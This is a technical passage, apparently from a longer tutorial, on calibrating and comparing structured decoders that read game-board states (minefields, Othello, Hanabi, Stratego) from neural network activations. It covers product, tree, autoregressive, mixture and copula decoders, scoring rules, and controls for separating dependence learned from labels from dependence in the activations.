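A model that passes on ordinary test data may still fail on a special population. In *Learning Gaia*, the TARP results for the test set were consistent with a good posterior. But for stars in the cluster Omega Centauri, the largest deviation was typically more than three standard errors, and the paper concludes that the model is unreliable there. A board decoder tested on random games could likewise fail on games between strong players.

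### Calibration of chosen events

Many users need the probabilities of only a few events rather than a distribution over all boards. *Calibrated Structured Prediction* (Kuleshov and Liang, 2015) defines calibration for a set of events that the user specifies for each input, such as "the most probable output is entirely correct" or "its third label is correct". The probabilities are calibrated if a fraction p of the events given probability p occur, averaged over inputs and over the events in each set.

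Averaging over events can hide errors. In an example by Kuleshov and Liang, one variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another is always 1. A forecaster gives each variable a probability of 0.75 of being 1. This matches the average across both variables, where three quarters of the outcomes are 1, but the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 1. Pooling all 64 squares in one reliability table can hide errors in the same way, as can pooling events about single squares with events about whole boards.

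Kuleshov and Liang correct miscalibrated event probabilities by training a second model on held-out data to predict whether each event occurs. In one experiment, a program read handwritten words and got 84% of letters and 45% of words right. Since the words had eight letters, independent errors at that rate would have left only 25% of words correct. A correction that used only the predicted word's length and whether it appeared in a dictionary cut the squared error of the whole-word probabilities to a fifth. For a decoded board, the correction could use whether the preferred board is legal in place of the dictionary check.

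*Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing* (Jagannatha and Yu, 2020) applied this approach to labelling every word in a sentence with its part of speech, where the event was that every label in the sentence was correct. Before correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 35.11 percentage points for the language model BERT. Adding a layer that models dependence between neighbouring labels reduced the gap only to 33.72 points, so a structured decoder also needs a calibration test. Correction with a second model reduced the gaps to 1.81 points without the layer and 2.29 points with it.

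Correcting each event's probability separately does not produce a joint distribution. The corrected probability of a complete board can exceed that of one of its squares, which is impossible in a joint distribution. Someone who needs consistent answers to many questions has to correct the joint distribution itself.

### Choosing the quantities and the number of positions

Modrák and colleagues recommend testing each variable, the joint likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the intended use. For a board, those quantities might be the number of pieces, legality, the number of neighbouring squares with different labels, and the distance from the board to which the probes give the highest probability. Researchers should write down the list before looking at the ranks, because testing enough quantities will eventually produce a failure by chance, and reporting only the passes can make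 a poor decoder look good.

If a correct decoder undergoes 64 independent tests, one per square, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests keeps the overall chance at or below 5% but makes each test less sensitive. If dependence is the main concern, the researcher can divide 2.5% among the 64 squares and the other 2.5% among five joint quantities. Each joint quantity then has a threshold of 0.5%, instead of the 0.07% from an equal division among all 69 tests.

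Quantities that duplicate each other need only one test. For example, the number of clear cells gives the same result as the number of mines, because one always falls when the other rises. Modrák and colleagues found that quantities based on the same inputs tend to deviate together, which makes a strict correction for multiple testing less urgent.

Detecting a small error takes far more positions than detecting a large one. In the two-cell minefield, ten fields are enough, because a correct decoder would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of putting the rank of the mine count in the middle half all ten times. If a set's true coverage is c, the standard error of its measured coverage over n independent positions is √(c(1 − c)/n).

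*VROOM-SBI* (Pal and Jagannathan, 2026) tested four models that estimate the properties of radio sources, using 200 cases for each. Intervals that should have contained the true value 68% of the time contained it between 62% and 95% of the time, depending on the quantity. The standard error for 200 cases is 3.3 percentage points. The 95% figure is clear evidence of miscalibration, but with 15 quantities tested, a single result of 62% could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 independent cases, the standard error would be 0.5 points.

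Researchers should take one position per game or resample whole games, as with the error counts. For a fixed amount of computing, Modrák and colleagues suggest keeping the number of positions close to the number of samples per position. They see little benefit in going far beyond 100 samples per position unless there are many thousands of positions. They prefer plots of the ranks to a pass-or-fail result, because the shape of a histogram shows what kind of error the decoder makes. With enough positions, even a harmless error will make the decoder fail a significance test, so the size of the gap between stated and measured coverage matters more than whether the decoder passes.

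## Building a decoder that models dependence

When squares depend on one another given the activations, a decoder needs a different joint distribution, because better marginals can't correct its whole-board probabilities. A table with a separate probability for each of the 3^64 boards would be far too large, so every practical structured decoder can represent only some kinds of dependence. The decoder also has to compute the probability of a given board, which joint log loss requires, and draw sample boards, which the coverage tests require. One of these tasks is easy for some decoders while the other is hard.

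The examples below use the two-cell minefield with exactly one mine, but the evidence now favours a mine in cell 1. The correct probabilities are 0.9 for "mine, clear" and 0.1 for "clear, mine", so the exact marginal probability of a mine is 0.9 for cell 1 and 0.1 for cell 2. All results for this minefield are calculations.

### Shared weights without dependence

The tensor product probe mentioned earlier shares weights between squares but still outputs a product, and its formula in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* shows why. The probe first turns the activations into a matrix B with 52 rows and 2 columns. Each square i has a learned vector r_i of 52 numbers, and each label c has a learned vector f_c of 2 numbers. The score for label c on square i is

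r_iᵀ B f_c

and a softmax over the three labels gives the probabilities for that square. All 64 squares therefore draw on the same 104 numbers in B. But the formula for one square's score does not contain the label of any other square. Once h is fixed, all 192 scores are fixed, and the probability of a board is the product of 64 softmax outputs.

Sharing weights makes the scores of different squares vary together across positions, but the decoder's squares are still independent once h is fixed. Training on the sum of the 64 log losses doesn't change this, because that sum is the joint log loss of the product decoder.

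The shared vectors could still be useful in a structured decoder. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's learned vector belong to squares adjacent to it on the board. A decoder that needs a score for every pair of squares could compute those scores from the vectors instead of learning each one separately.

### Restricting a product to legal boards

The simplest structured decoder multiplies one factor per square, sets the result to zero for illegal boards and rescales the rest:

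q(s | h) = f_1(s_1 | h) × … × f_n(s_n | h) / Z(h) if s is legal, and 0 otherwise

Z(h) is the sum of the products over all legal boards. It is tempting to use the probes' calibrated marginals as the factors, but this can make the decoder overconfident:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Correct probability | Product of marginals | Marginals, legal boards only | Factors with odds of 3 to 1, legal boards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
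| mine | clear | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.988 | 0.9 |
| clear | mine | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| mine | mine | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| clear | clear | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The error comes from applying the rule of exactly one mine twice. Suppose the evidence about cell 1 alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for a mine, and the evidence about cell 2 alone gives odds of 3 to 1 against. Under the rule, both pieces of evidence favor the same board, so the correct odds for that board are 9 to 1. The exact marginals of 0.9 and 0.1 already include the rule. Restricting their product to legal boards applies it again and gives odds of 81 to 1. Factors of 0.75 and 0.25, which leave the rule out, give the correct 9 to 1 after the same restriction.

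Joint log loss improves despite this harm. Rescaling raises the probability of every legal board, so it always lowers the joint loss, by −log Z(h) in each position. Here the joint loss falls from 0.94 to 0.65 bits, and the lowest attainable value is 0.47. However, the log loss for cell 1 alone rises from 0.47 to 0.65 bits. Over 1,000 such fields, cell 2 contains about 100 mines, but the restricted decoder predicts about 12.

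Restricting the product of marginals to legal boards changes the marginals only slightly when no single cell has a large probability. If ten mines are placed at random among 64 cells, all the marginals are equal and the restricted product is exactly right. The change is larger for a king hidden in fog whose exact marginals are 0.5 for one square and 0.05 for each of ten others. Allowing only boards with one king raises the 0.5 to 0.66.

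One remedy is to train the factors with the restriction in place. The loss is then

−log f_1(s_1 | h) − … − log f_n(s_n | h) + log Z(h)

where s is the true board. Its derivative with respect to log f_i(c | h) is the decoder's probability for label c on square i after the restriction, minus 1 if c is the true label and minus 0 if it is not. Training therefore adjusts the final probabilities and not the factors themselves, which need not be probabilities at all. In the minefield, odds of 9 to 1 for cell 1 and even odds for cell 2 would work just as well as 3 to 1 and 1 to 3.

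Another remedy keeps the calibrated marginals and rescales the factors until the restricted decoder reproduces them. This method, called iterative proportional fitting, goes through the squares in turn, multiplies each label's factor by the desired marginal and divides it by the current one, and repeats until the factors stop changing. In the minefield, one correction of cell 1 returns its mine probability from 0.988 to 0.9. The method works only if some distribution over legal boards has the desired marginals. Separately trained probes might output mine probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for the two cells, but these must sum to 1 when there is always exactly one mine.

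We can sample by scaling the factors to add up to 1 on each square, drawing boards from their product, and discarding the illegal ones. This takes about seven attempts per board for ten mines among 64 cells, but about four billion for 32 copies of the two-cell minefield. Z(h) is fast to compute for a rule about counts, because the recursion given earlier for the number of wrong squares also works here. For Othello, no comparably simple rule describes which boards can arise in play. Whatever the rule, this decoder can't represent dependence between squares beyond what the rule creates.

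### Keeping track of what is possible

Some game programs use only the list of possible states. *Modeling Uncertainty* (Morenville and Piette, 2025) gives each hidden piece a set of identities it could still have, and a constraint fixes how many pieces of each identity exist. In Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of their pieces, a piece that moves cannot be a flag or a bomb. Removing those identities from its set can determine what other pieces must be.

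 To draw a complete state, the program assigns identities to the pieces one at a time and updates the constraints after each assignment.

How the program draws each identity affects how often it samples each arrangement. Suppose three hidden pieces are one flag and two soldiers, and the three possible arrangements are equally likely. If the program gives "flag" and "soldier" equal chances for the first piece, that piece is the flag in half of the samples instead of a third. Morenville and Piette also built a version that draws from estimated marginals, which it recalculates after each assignment. It estimates them with belief propagation, which repeatedly passes messages between pieces and constraints about which identities are likely. These marginals approximate how often each identity occurs among the possible arrangements, and don't account for how opponents tend to play.

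In a small version of Stratego and in the bidding game Goofspiel, players with the estimated marginals won between 50.1% and 50.9% of games against otherwise identical players without them. Each pairing played 1,000 games, giving a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the experiment found no measurable benefit. This result is weak evidence about calibration, because a player can choose the same move under quite different beliefs.

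### Pair tables and trees

A pairwise graphical model adds a score for each chosen pair of squares to the scores for single squares:

q(s | h) = exp[ sum over i of a_i(s_i, h) + sum over chosen pairs of b_ij(s_i, s_j, h) ] / Z(h)

Each b_ij is a table of nine scores, one for each combination of labels on squares i and j. In the minefield, very low scores for "mine, mine" and "clear, clear" impose the rule that exactly one of the two cells has a mine. The single-cell odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 then determine the relative probability of the two remaining combinations.

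The training loss is again −log q for the true board, but Z(h) is harder to compute because it now sums over all boards. If the pairs link each square only to its neighbours in the same row and column, a program can compute this sum exactly by going square by square and keeping one running total for each labelling of the eight most recent squares. This takes about 1.3 million multiplications per position. With all 2,016 pairs, an exact sum is generally infeasible. A common substitute is to train the model to predict each square from the true labels of all the others. This avoids computing Z(h), but sampling still requires many rounds of redrawing one square at a time.

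Both problems disappear if the chosen pairs form a tree, with no loops. Pick any square as the root and write

q(s | h) = q(s_root | h) × product over the other squares of q(s_i | s_parent(i), h)

Each factor in the tree is an ordinary probability, so there is no normalizing constant Z(h) to compute. The loss is a sum of log losses, and sampling starts at the root and works outwards. With linear readouts from 512 activations, the 63 tables for an Othello board need about 290,000 weights, three times as many as separate linear probes. The simplest tree is a chain, which is the natural choice for a path of hidden states.

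A tree with exact tables recovers the sum of the mutual information over its pairs, which is the information that the two squares in each pair give about each other. It loses the rest of the total correlation. In the earlier test case, where four variables each copy a hidden coin with probability 0.9, each pair shares 0.32 bits, so a tree with three pairs recovers 0.96 of the 1.20 bits of total correlation.

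Trees and neighbour models fail when dependence involves many cells at once. Suppose three cells always hold an even number of mines, with all four such arrangements equally likely. Any two cells are then independent, so no pairwise model, including a tree, can recover any of the 1 bit of total correlation. Trees have a similar problem when the number of mines is fixed. With ten mines among 64 cells, the best tree recovers about 0.01 bits of the 2.9 bits of total correlation. A model with all 2,016 pairs could impose that count, because a penalty on (count − 10)² expands into scores for single cells and pairs. However, computing its Z(h) efficiently would require using the count rule directly.

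### Predicting one square after another

Any joint distribution can be written with the chain rule:

q(s | h) = q(s_1 | h) × q(s_2 | s_1, h) × … × q(s_n | s_1, …, s_(n−1), h)

A decoder of this kind, usually called *autoregressive*, takes the activations and the labels chosen so far and outputs probabilities for the next square. In the minefield, it assigns probability 0.9 to a mine in cell 1. It then assigns a mine in cell 2 probability 0 if cell 1 has the mine, and probability 1 otherwise. This produces the correct joint distribution without a list of legal boards.

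During training, the decoder receives the true labels of the earlier squares (*teacher forcing*), and the loss is the sum of the log losses for all squares. A transformer can compute every term for a known board in one pass, but sampling a board takes 64 steps because each square depends on the labels already drawn. The decoder outputs the marginal of the first square directly, but the marginal of a later square usually has to be estimated from many samples.

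Teacher forcing also has a weakness, because the decoder trains on true partial boards. When sampling, it may draw a wrong label early and then have to continue from a partial board that never appeared in training. The order of the squares can matter too, as the order of the words did for one version of the language model Dream.

The decoder may also put a little probability on illegal boards, but discarding them is much safer here than with a product of marginals. If illegal boards have a share ε of the probability, discarding them changes the probability of any event by at most ε. In the minefield, ε is 0.18 for the product of marginals, while a well-trained autoregressive decoder can bring it close to zero.

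### Beliefs about hidden cards and pieces

The largest structured decoders of hidden states come from game-playing programs. Their input is what a player has observed in the game, not another network's activations, so they provide evidence about the decoding methods but not about probing.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. With two players, there are about 6.2 × 10^13 possible pairs of hands at the start. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that approximates the distribution over hidden cards with a product of one distribution per card. When a player acts, the program samples complete hands, finds those in which the player's strategy would have chosen that action, and uses them to update each card's distribution.

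Foerster and colleagues point out that a product ignores the dependence between hands dealt from one deck, and that the separate distributions may not even be the marginals of any joint distribution. Their correction repeatedly recalculates the probability that slot i holds card c as proportional to

(copies of c not yet seen − expected copies of c in the other slots) × hint_i(c) × L_i(c)

where hint_i(c) is 1 if the hints allow card c in slot i and 0 if they do not, and L_i(c) is the factor learned from players' actions.

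This correction can overshoot, as it does in the minefield example. Suppose two slots hold one "mine" card and one "clear" card, with mine-to-clear factors of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. The probability that slot 1 holds the mine starts at 0.75, and the first round of correction raises it to 0.9, the right answer. Further rounds raise it to 0.964, then 0.988, and eventually to 1, because they count each slot's own evidence again through the other slot. The effect should be much weaker in Hanabi, where many cards are usually unseen. Foerster and colleagues also limit the number of rounds and, for stability, mix in 1% of a belief that leaves out the factors learned from actions.

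Including the information in players' actions reduced the uncertainty in these beliefs, measured by average log loss per card, by about 40% compared with using only hints and card counts. This loss measures only the marginals, so it does not show how well the product of the marginals represents complete hands.

*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaced the product with an autoregressive decoder. One recurrent network summarises everything a player has observed, and another predicts the player's own cards from oldest to newest, using the cards already predicted. The program chooses a move by simulating play from many sampled hands, so it needs complete hands. It discards hands that contradict what the player can see, and returns to its original strategy if too few remain. This happened in 0.1% of games when the program played each sample to the end, and in 0.0083% when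 it stopped each one after a few moves.

Hu and colleagues compared the decoder's log loss per card with that of the exact marginals over 1,000 games. The decoder did considerably better than a belief based only on hints and card counts but worse than the exact marginals, especially late in the game. The comparison probably understates the shortfall, because the decoder is given the earlier cards in the hand when it predicts each card, while the exact marginals do not use them. An exact joint distribution would have had a loss per card no higher than that of the exact marginals.

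Learned beliefs mainly saved time. With five-card hands, search with exact beliefs took 215 seconds per game and scored 24.52 out of 25, while search with learned beliefs took 47 seconds and scored 24.48. With six cards, the times were 1,747 and 42 seconds. With seven, the exact method ran out of memory. However, a learned belief applies only to the kind of play it was trained on. When both players used search instead of just one player, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34, which Hu and colleagues attribute to beliefs that no longer matched the partner's behaviour.

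Ataraxos uses the same approach for Stratego, which has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* describes Ataraxos's belief network, in which one part processes the board and move history and another predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces, row by row. The network has 57 million parameters and took four days to train on four graphics processors. During training, the program randomly switched off some of the network's units to help it handle human opponents who play differently from the program.

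The paper's evidence for the quality of these beliefs is playing strength, measured by Elo rating. Search rated 2218 with the learned beliefs (95% interval 2177 to 2266) and 2148 with beliefs that assumed the opponent played at random (95% interval 2108 to 2188). The learned beliefs therefore probably helped, but the ratings don't measure whether arrangements given a probability of 1% occur 1% of the time.

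To decode a board from a trained network this way, a researcher would keep the part that predicts one variable after another and use the network's frozen activations instead of the part that reads the game. The predicting part can learn the rules of the game from its training labels, so good results would not show how much of the dependence between variables came from the activations.

### Mixtures with a shared hidden cause

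A mixture averages several product decoders:

q(s | h) = sum over z of w_z(h) × q_1(s_1 | z, h) × … × q_n(s_n | z, h)

The hidden cause z takes one of K values, and the weights w_z(h) sum to 1. The squares are independent given z, but dependent when z is unknown. The minefield needs K = 2. One component has a weight of 0.9 and always places the mine in cell 1, and the other always places it in cell 2. A mixture is also suitable when it is uncertain which of two games a network is following, or when some boards are harder to decode as a whole than others.

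A board's probability is a sum of K products, and the training loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. Computing it takes about K times as much computation as a single product. Sampling takes less, because it draws z first and then draws each square from that one component. The components can become nearly identical during training, which leaves an ordinary product decoder. If they start out identical, gradient descent cannot separate them, so they need different starting weights.

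Strict rules can require an enormous number of components. If every board must have exactly ten mines, every component must always produce exactly ten. A component whose cells are independent can do this only if every cell is certain, so each component describes a single board. For 64 cells, an exact mixture needs about 150 billion components.

Nesting mixtures and products inside one another makes them more compact. Such models are called *probabilistic circuits*, and a hidden Markov model is one example, with a hidden cause that changes from step to step. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, used one to correct masked diffusion language models, which otherwise fill in several words independently. Their method, CoDD, multiplies the network's marginals by the circuit's joint distribution:

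q(x | context) = p_circuit(x) × p_1(x_1 | context) × … × p_n(x_n | context) / Z

The circuit's structure splits the sum over all sequences into separate sums for individual words, so Z can be calculated in one pass. Li and colleagues used a hidden Markov model with 1,024 hidden states as the circuit and trained it on the outputs of a frozen language model in about three hours on one graphics processor. The circuit added 4–5% to the running time of the model Dream.

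On school-level mathematics problems, CoDD raised Dream's accuracy from 56.2% to 67.0% when the model wrote its answers in 128 steps, and from 34.0% to 56.4% with 64 steps. With fewer steps, the model fills in more words at once, so dependence between them matters more. The gains were smaller with another model, LLaDA, and accuracy fell slightly in 2 of 36 comparisons. On encyclopedia text, the circuit also gave true continuations a much higher probability than the product did. Modelling dependence therefore improves prediction, but Li and colleagues did not test the joint probabilities for calibration.

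When at least 80% of the words were missing, the circuit gave the true text a lower probability than the product did, so CoDD switches the circuit off when too many words are missing. Li and colleagues suggest that dependence changes as the text fills in, while the circuit stays the same. Another difficulty is that a fixed correction to frozen marginals may not fit every input. In the minefield, the two legal boards need correction weights in the ratio 1 to 9 to restore the right answer when the marginals are 0.9 and 0.1, but 2 to 3 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. Training the network and the circuit together, which the method allows, would let the network output factors that leave out the rule.

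### Copulas on top of calibrated marginals

A copula adds dependence without changing the marginals. For continuous quantities, the joint density is the product of the marginal densities and a copula density, as in the wind forecasts discussed earlier. A version for labels, the Gaussian copula, uses a hidden normal variable g_i for each square. Divide the range of g_i into one interval per label, so that g_i falls in the interval for label c with probability q_i(c | h). Then

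q(s | h) = P(g_1 is in the interval for s_1, …, g_n is in the interval for s_n)

where the g_i have a joint normal distribution with correlation matrix R. Whatever R is, the decoder reproduces each probe's marginals exactly, so calibrating single squares first and then fitting R keeps them calibrated.

In the minefield, cell 1 holds a mine when g_1 is below 1.28, which has a probability of 0.9, and cell 2 holds one when g_2 is below −1.28, which has a probability of 0.1. A correlation of −1 makes g_2 equal to −g_1, so exactly one cell always holds a mine. A slightly weaker correlation gives some probability to impossible boards. With marginals of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.9, they receive 14%.

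A Gaussian copula can't impose the rule that exactly one of three cells holds the mine. Under this rule, no two cells can both hold a mine, so every pair would need a correlation of −1, which is impossible for three variables. With three labels, the results also depend on the order in which the intervals are arranged.

Sampling a board from the copula only requires drawing one set of normal variables and reading off the labels, but computing the probability of a given board is hard because it requires an integral with one dimension per uncertain square. Researchers can fit the 2,016 correlations for an Othello board using pairs of squares, but they then need simulation to report a joint log loss. If a few shared hidden factors produce all the correlations, the integral has only one dimension per factor, and the copula becomes a mixture with a continuous hidden cause.

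### Matching the decoder to the dependence

The next table compares calculated losses for four patterns in which every cell has equal chances given the evidence. The losses are in bits above the lowest attainable joint log loss, assuming exact marginals and ideal training. An autoregressive decoder can in principle reach zero on all four.

| Pattern | Product | Product of marginals, legal boards only | Best tree | Mixture components needed for zero loss |
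|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate pairs of cells, one mine in each pair | 32 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 billion |
| 64 cells with exactly ten mines | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 150 billion |
| Three cells with an even number of mines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Four copies of a hidden coin, each correct with probability 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 2 |

The zeros for legal boards depend on the marginals being equal, as the 0.988 in the two-cell minefield shows. When the marginals are unequal, the factors have to be trained with the restriction or rescaled to match them.

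The measured errors can guide the choice of decoder. If the excess covariance is mostly in a few pairs of squares, a tree may be enough, and its tables are easy to inspect. If many squares are wrong together in some positions, a mixture with a few components is a sensible first attempt. Where a simple rule fixes a count, it is easiest to build the rule into the decoder. An autoregressive decoder makes the fewest assumptions but has more to learn, because on a 64-square board with three labels, there are 3^63 possible combinations of labels before the last square, and training covers only a tiny fraction of them.

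## Comparing decoders and finding where the dependence came from

A researcher choosing between a product decoder and several structured ones needs a score that depends on the whole board. A good score shows only that a decoder predicts boards well. The decoder may have learned from its training labels which square values tend to occur together, so the researcher needs further comparisons to find out what the network contributed.

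### Joint log loss

The *joint log loss* is −log q(s | h) averaged over held-out positions, where s is the true board. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster does best on average by stating the distribution that generates the outcomes, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The joint log loss is strictly proper because a decoder's average loss exceeds the lowest attainable value by its KL divergence from the correct distribution.

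The sum of 64 single-square log losses is not strictly proper for whole boards. Two decoders with the same marginals get the same total even if their joint distributions differ, so the total does not reward a structured decoder for the dependence it models.

One position can dominate the joint log loss. A single mistake in a hand-written legality rule can lead a decoder to give the true board zero probability, which makes its average loss infinite. Mixing in 1% of a product distribution that gives every board a nonzero probability prevents this and raises the loss by at most 0.015 bits in any position. The loss depends on how informative the decoder's predictions are as well as on their calibration, so the decoder with the lowest loss still needs the coverage tests.

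### The cost of ignoring dependence

If the product decoder has exact marginals and the structured decoder has the exact joint distribution, the difference between their joint log losses is the average total correlation given the activations. If the marginals are exact but the structured decoder is not, the difference underestimates this average.

The difference can be misleading when the two decoders have different marginals. Take the earlier pair of independent cells, whose exact mine probabilities are both 0.9 in half of the positions and both 0.1 in the other half. Suppose that linear probes cannot distinguish the two kinds of position and always output 0.5, while a structured decoder with a more powerful readout outputs the exact probabilities. The structured decoder's loss is 1.06 bits lower, although there is no dependence to model.

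The drop in joint loss can also underestimate the dependence. In the minefield with exact marginals of 0.9 and 0.1, the total correlation is 0.47 bits, but restricting the product of those marginals to legal boards lowers the loss by only 0.29 bits because it distorts the marginals. In both examples the decoders' single-cell log losses differ, so researchers should report these next to the joint losses. They should also compare the decoders on the same positions and resample whole games to estimate the uncertainty in the difference.

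### Scores for decoders that can only be sampled

The *energy score* needs only sample boards, so it also works for decoders such as Gaussian copulas, whose exact probabilities are hard to compute. Write the true board as a list of numbers y, and let X and X′ be two independent samples from the decoder. The score, which is better when lower, is

average of |X − y|^a − ½ × average of |X − X′|^a

where |X − y| is the straight-line distance. Subtracting the distance between samples keeps the score from favouring decoders that are too certain. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, explain that the energy score is strictly proper when the exponent a is between 0 and 2, but that at exactly 2 it depends only on the means.

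If each cell of a board is 0 or 1, the squared distance between two boards is the number of cells on which they differ. An energy score that uses this count therefore has an exponent of 2 and is the same for any two decoders with the same marginals. With an exponent of 1, the score on the two-cell minefield is 0.354 for the exact posterior and 0.427 for the product decoder.

For 32 copies of that minefield, the calculated energy scores are 2.817 and 2.823, a difference of 0.2%, while the joint log loss doubles from 32 to 64 bits. With 100 samples from the exact posterior, the random error in the distance from the truth is about 0.05, roughly nine times the difference between the two scores. Pic and colleagues cite similar findings for normal distributions, where the energy score is more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in dependence, and discriminates less well as the number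 of variables grows.

The *variogram score*, which Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) introduced in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, compares differences between pairs of variables:

sum over pairs of w_ij × (average of |X_i − X_j|^a − |y_i − y_j|^a)²

The weights w_ij let the user emphasise some pairs, such as neighbouring squares. For cells that are 0 or 1, the average is the predicted probability that the two cells differ, whatever the exponent. In the minefield with exactly one mine, the exact posterior scores 0 and the product decoder 0.25.

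The variogram score can miss errors in the marginals. Pic and colleagues note that it cannot detect an equal bias in every variable. On a board, the score stays the same if a decoder swaps "mine" and "clear" everywhere. When the correct probabilities for the two legal boards are 0.9 and 0.1, a decoder that reverses them still gets a perfect score of 0, although its joint log loss is 3.0 bits instead of 0.47. The variogram score also misses dependence that appears only in groups of three or more variables. If three cells always hold an even number of mines and the four possible boards are equally likely, each pair of cells is independent, so the product decoder gets the same variogram score as the exact posterior. The energy score distinguishes them, giving 0.561 for the product decoder and 0.530 for the exact posterior.

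In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) measured how often such scores detect an error from a limited test set. They built pairs of continuous distributions that differed in one respect and set the size of each difference so that log loss would detect it 80% of the time with 30 test cases and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the detection rate at the best number of samples, averaged over problems of different sizes.

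| Error in the forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 83% | 10% |
| Equal correlations between all variables left out | 25% | 24% |
| Correlations within separate pairs left out | 11% | 21% |
| One component of a mixture left out | 10% | 8% |

Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of test cases to match log loss at detecting errors in correlation. Large errors are easier to detect. When the team removed every correlation from a model of 9,864 solar-power variables, both scores detected the error every time.

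A decoder should therefore report exact probabilities if it can. If it can only produce samples, it can be evaluated with several scores that each target one feature, as Pic and colleagues recommend. They show that a proper score is still proper when applied to a number calculated from the forecast and the outcome. For example, with exactly ten mines among 64 cells, the energy score of the mine count alone is 0 for the exact posterior and about 0.7 for the product decoder.

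### Dependence learned from the labels

Suppose every training field has exactly one mine in its two cells. A structured decoder will learn this from the labels and reach a loss of 1 bit, even if the network's activations carry no information about the field. The product decoder will stay at 2 bits. The same can happen on an Othello board, because every label comes from a legal game.

Four decoders can separate what the labels contribute from what the activations contribute:

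- The *no-activation decoder* is structured but receives nothing from the network. It learns how often complete boards occur.
- The *product decoder* multiplies the marginals that probes read from the activations.
- The *marginals-only decoder* is structured and receives the probes' probabilities for each square, but not the activations.
- The *full decoder* is structured and receives both those probabilities and the activations.

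The three structured decoders should have the same design and training boards. The probes' probabilities must be computed on games they weren't trained on, since probes are usually overconfident on their training games.

The no-activation decoder's loss minus the full decoder's loss measures all the information the activations add about the board. The product decoder's loss minus the marginals-only decoder's loss measures the gain from dependence that a decoder can learn from labels and apply to known marginals. Both interpretations assume that the decoders are close to the best possible for their inputs.

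The marginals-only decoder's loss minus the full decoder's loss measures what the activations add beyond the marginals and the rules. If the marginals are exact given the activations, the activations can improve the probabilities of combinations of squares but not of any single square, so the whole difference is information about dependence between squares.

In the earlier test case with four copies of a hidden coin, the product decoder's loss on inputs whose readings cancel is 0.60 bits higher than the exact posterior's. The marginals-only decoder can recover 0.34 bits of that gap from the labels. Recovering the other 0.26 bits requires the copying probability, which can only come from the activations.

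This subtraction extends a method from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) from single properties to whole boards. They trained one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with a network's activations, then subtracted the losses. For the language model ELMo, the baseline was the layer that encodes each word without its context. Comparing a probe on the baseline alone with a probe on a later layer alone gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech for the next layer and 0.16 for the last. When the later layer's probe also received the baseline, the figures rose to 0.22 and 0.20, so some of the apparent loss between layers was information that the baseline already contained. For the same reason, the full decoder should receive the marginals explicitly, even though the probes computed them from the activations.

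### Controls and a worked case

Repeating the procedure on a network of the same design with random weights helps to rule out other explanations for the last difference. An untrained network's activations can retain much of the input, as the high probe scores on Ehrlich and colleagues' untrained networks showed, and a powerful decoder may compute the dependence from that input.

The other control trains and tests the full decoder with the correct marginals but with activations from a different game. The decoder keeps the same number of inputs and weights but loses the activations' information about the position. Shuffling activations within a game would remove too little of that information, because consecutive positions share most of their pieces.

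All the losses in the next table are invented, in bits per board.

| Decoder | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Product | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Marginals only | 9.5 | 28.0 |
| Full | 8.0 | 27.7 |
| Full, with activations from another game | 9.6 | 28.1 |

With the trained network, the activations lower the loss from 40.0 to 8.0 bits. The full decoder is 6.0 bits better than the product decoder, but a decoder that uses the activations only through the marginals gains 4.5 of those bits. The remaining gap of 1.5 bits is the evidence for dependence in the activations. It disappears when the activations come from another game, so the decoder's size does not explain it. With the untrained network, the same gap is only 0.3 bits, which suggests that training made most of the dependence available. However, the untrained network's marginals leave much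 more of the board unknown, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable.

Some of the 1.5 bits could still come from better predictions of single squares, if the full decoder reads the activations better than the probes do. To check, the researcher can calculate the full decoder's own marginals and retrain the marginals-only decoder on them. If its loss falls from 9.5 to 8.9 bits, only 0.9 of the 1.5 bits remain as evidence of dependence.

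The difference at this step can be small even if the network represents the rules. If a rule never changes, every structured decoder learns it from the labels, so a network that represents it perfectly gains nothing in the comparison. Marginals can also carry information about dependence. In the coin example, the marginals after a single reading depend on the copying probability, so they give some information about its value. Both effects make the last difference a conservative estimate. Mixtures of games, like those of Chawla and colleagues, suit this test better than ordinary Othello because the rule in a mixture depends on the input.

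### Floors and ceilings for a probe score

A gap of 1.5 bits could be most of what is available or very little of it. Garg addresses this problem for ordinary probes by placing each score between a *floor*, which is the best prediction from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a *ceiling*, which is the best prediction from the full input. The range between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

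(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

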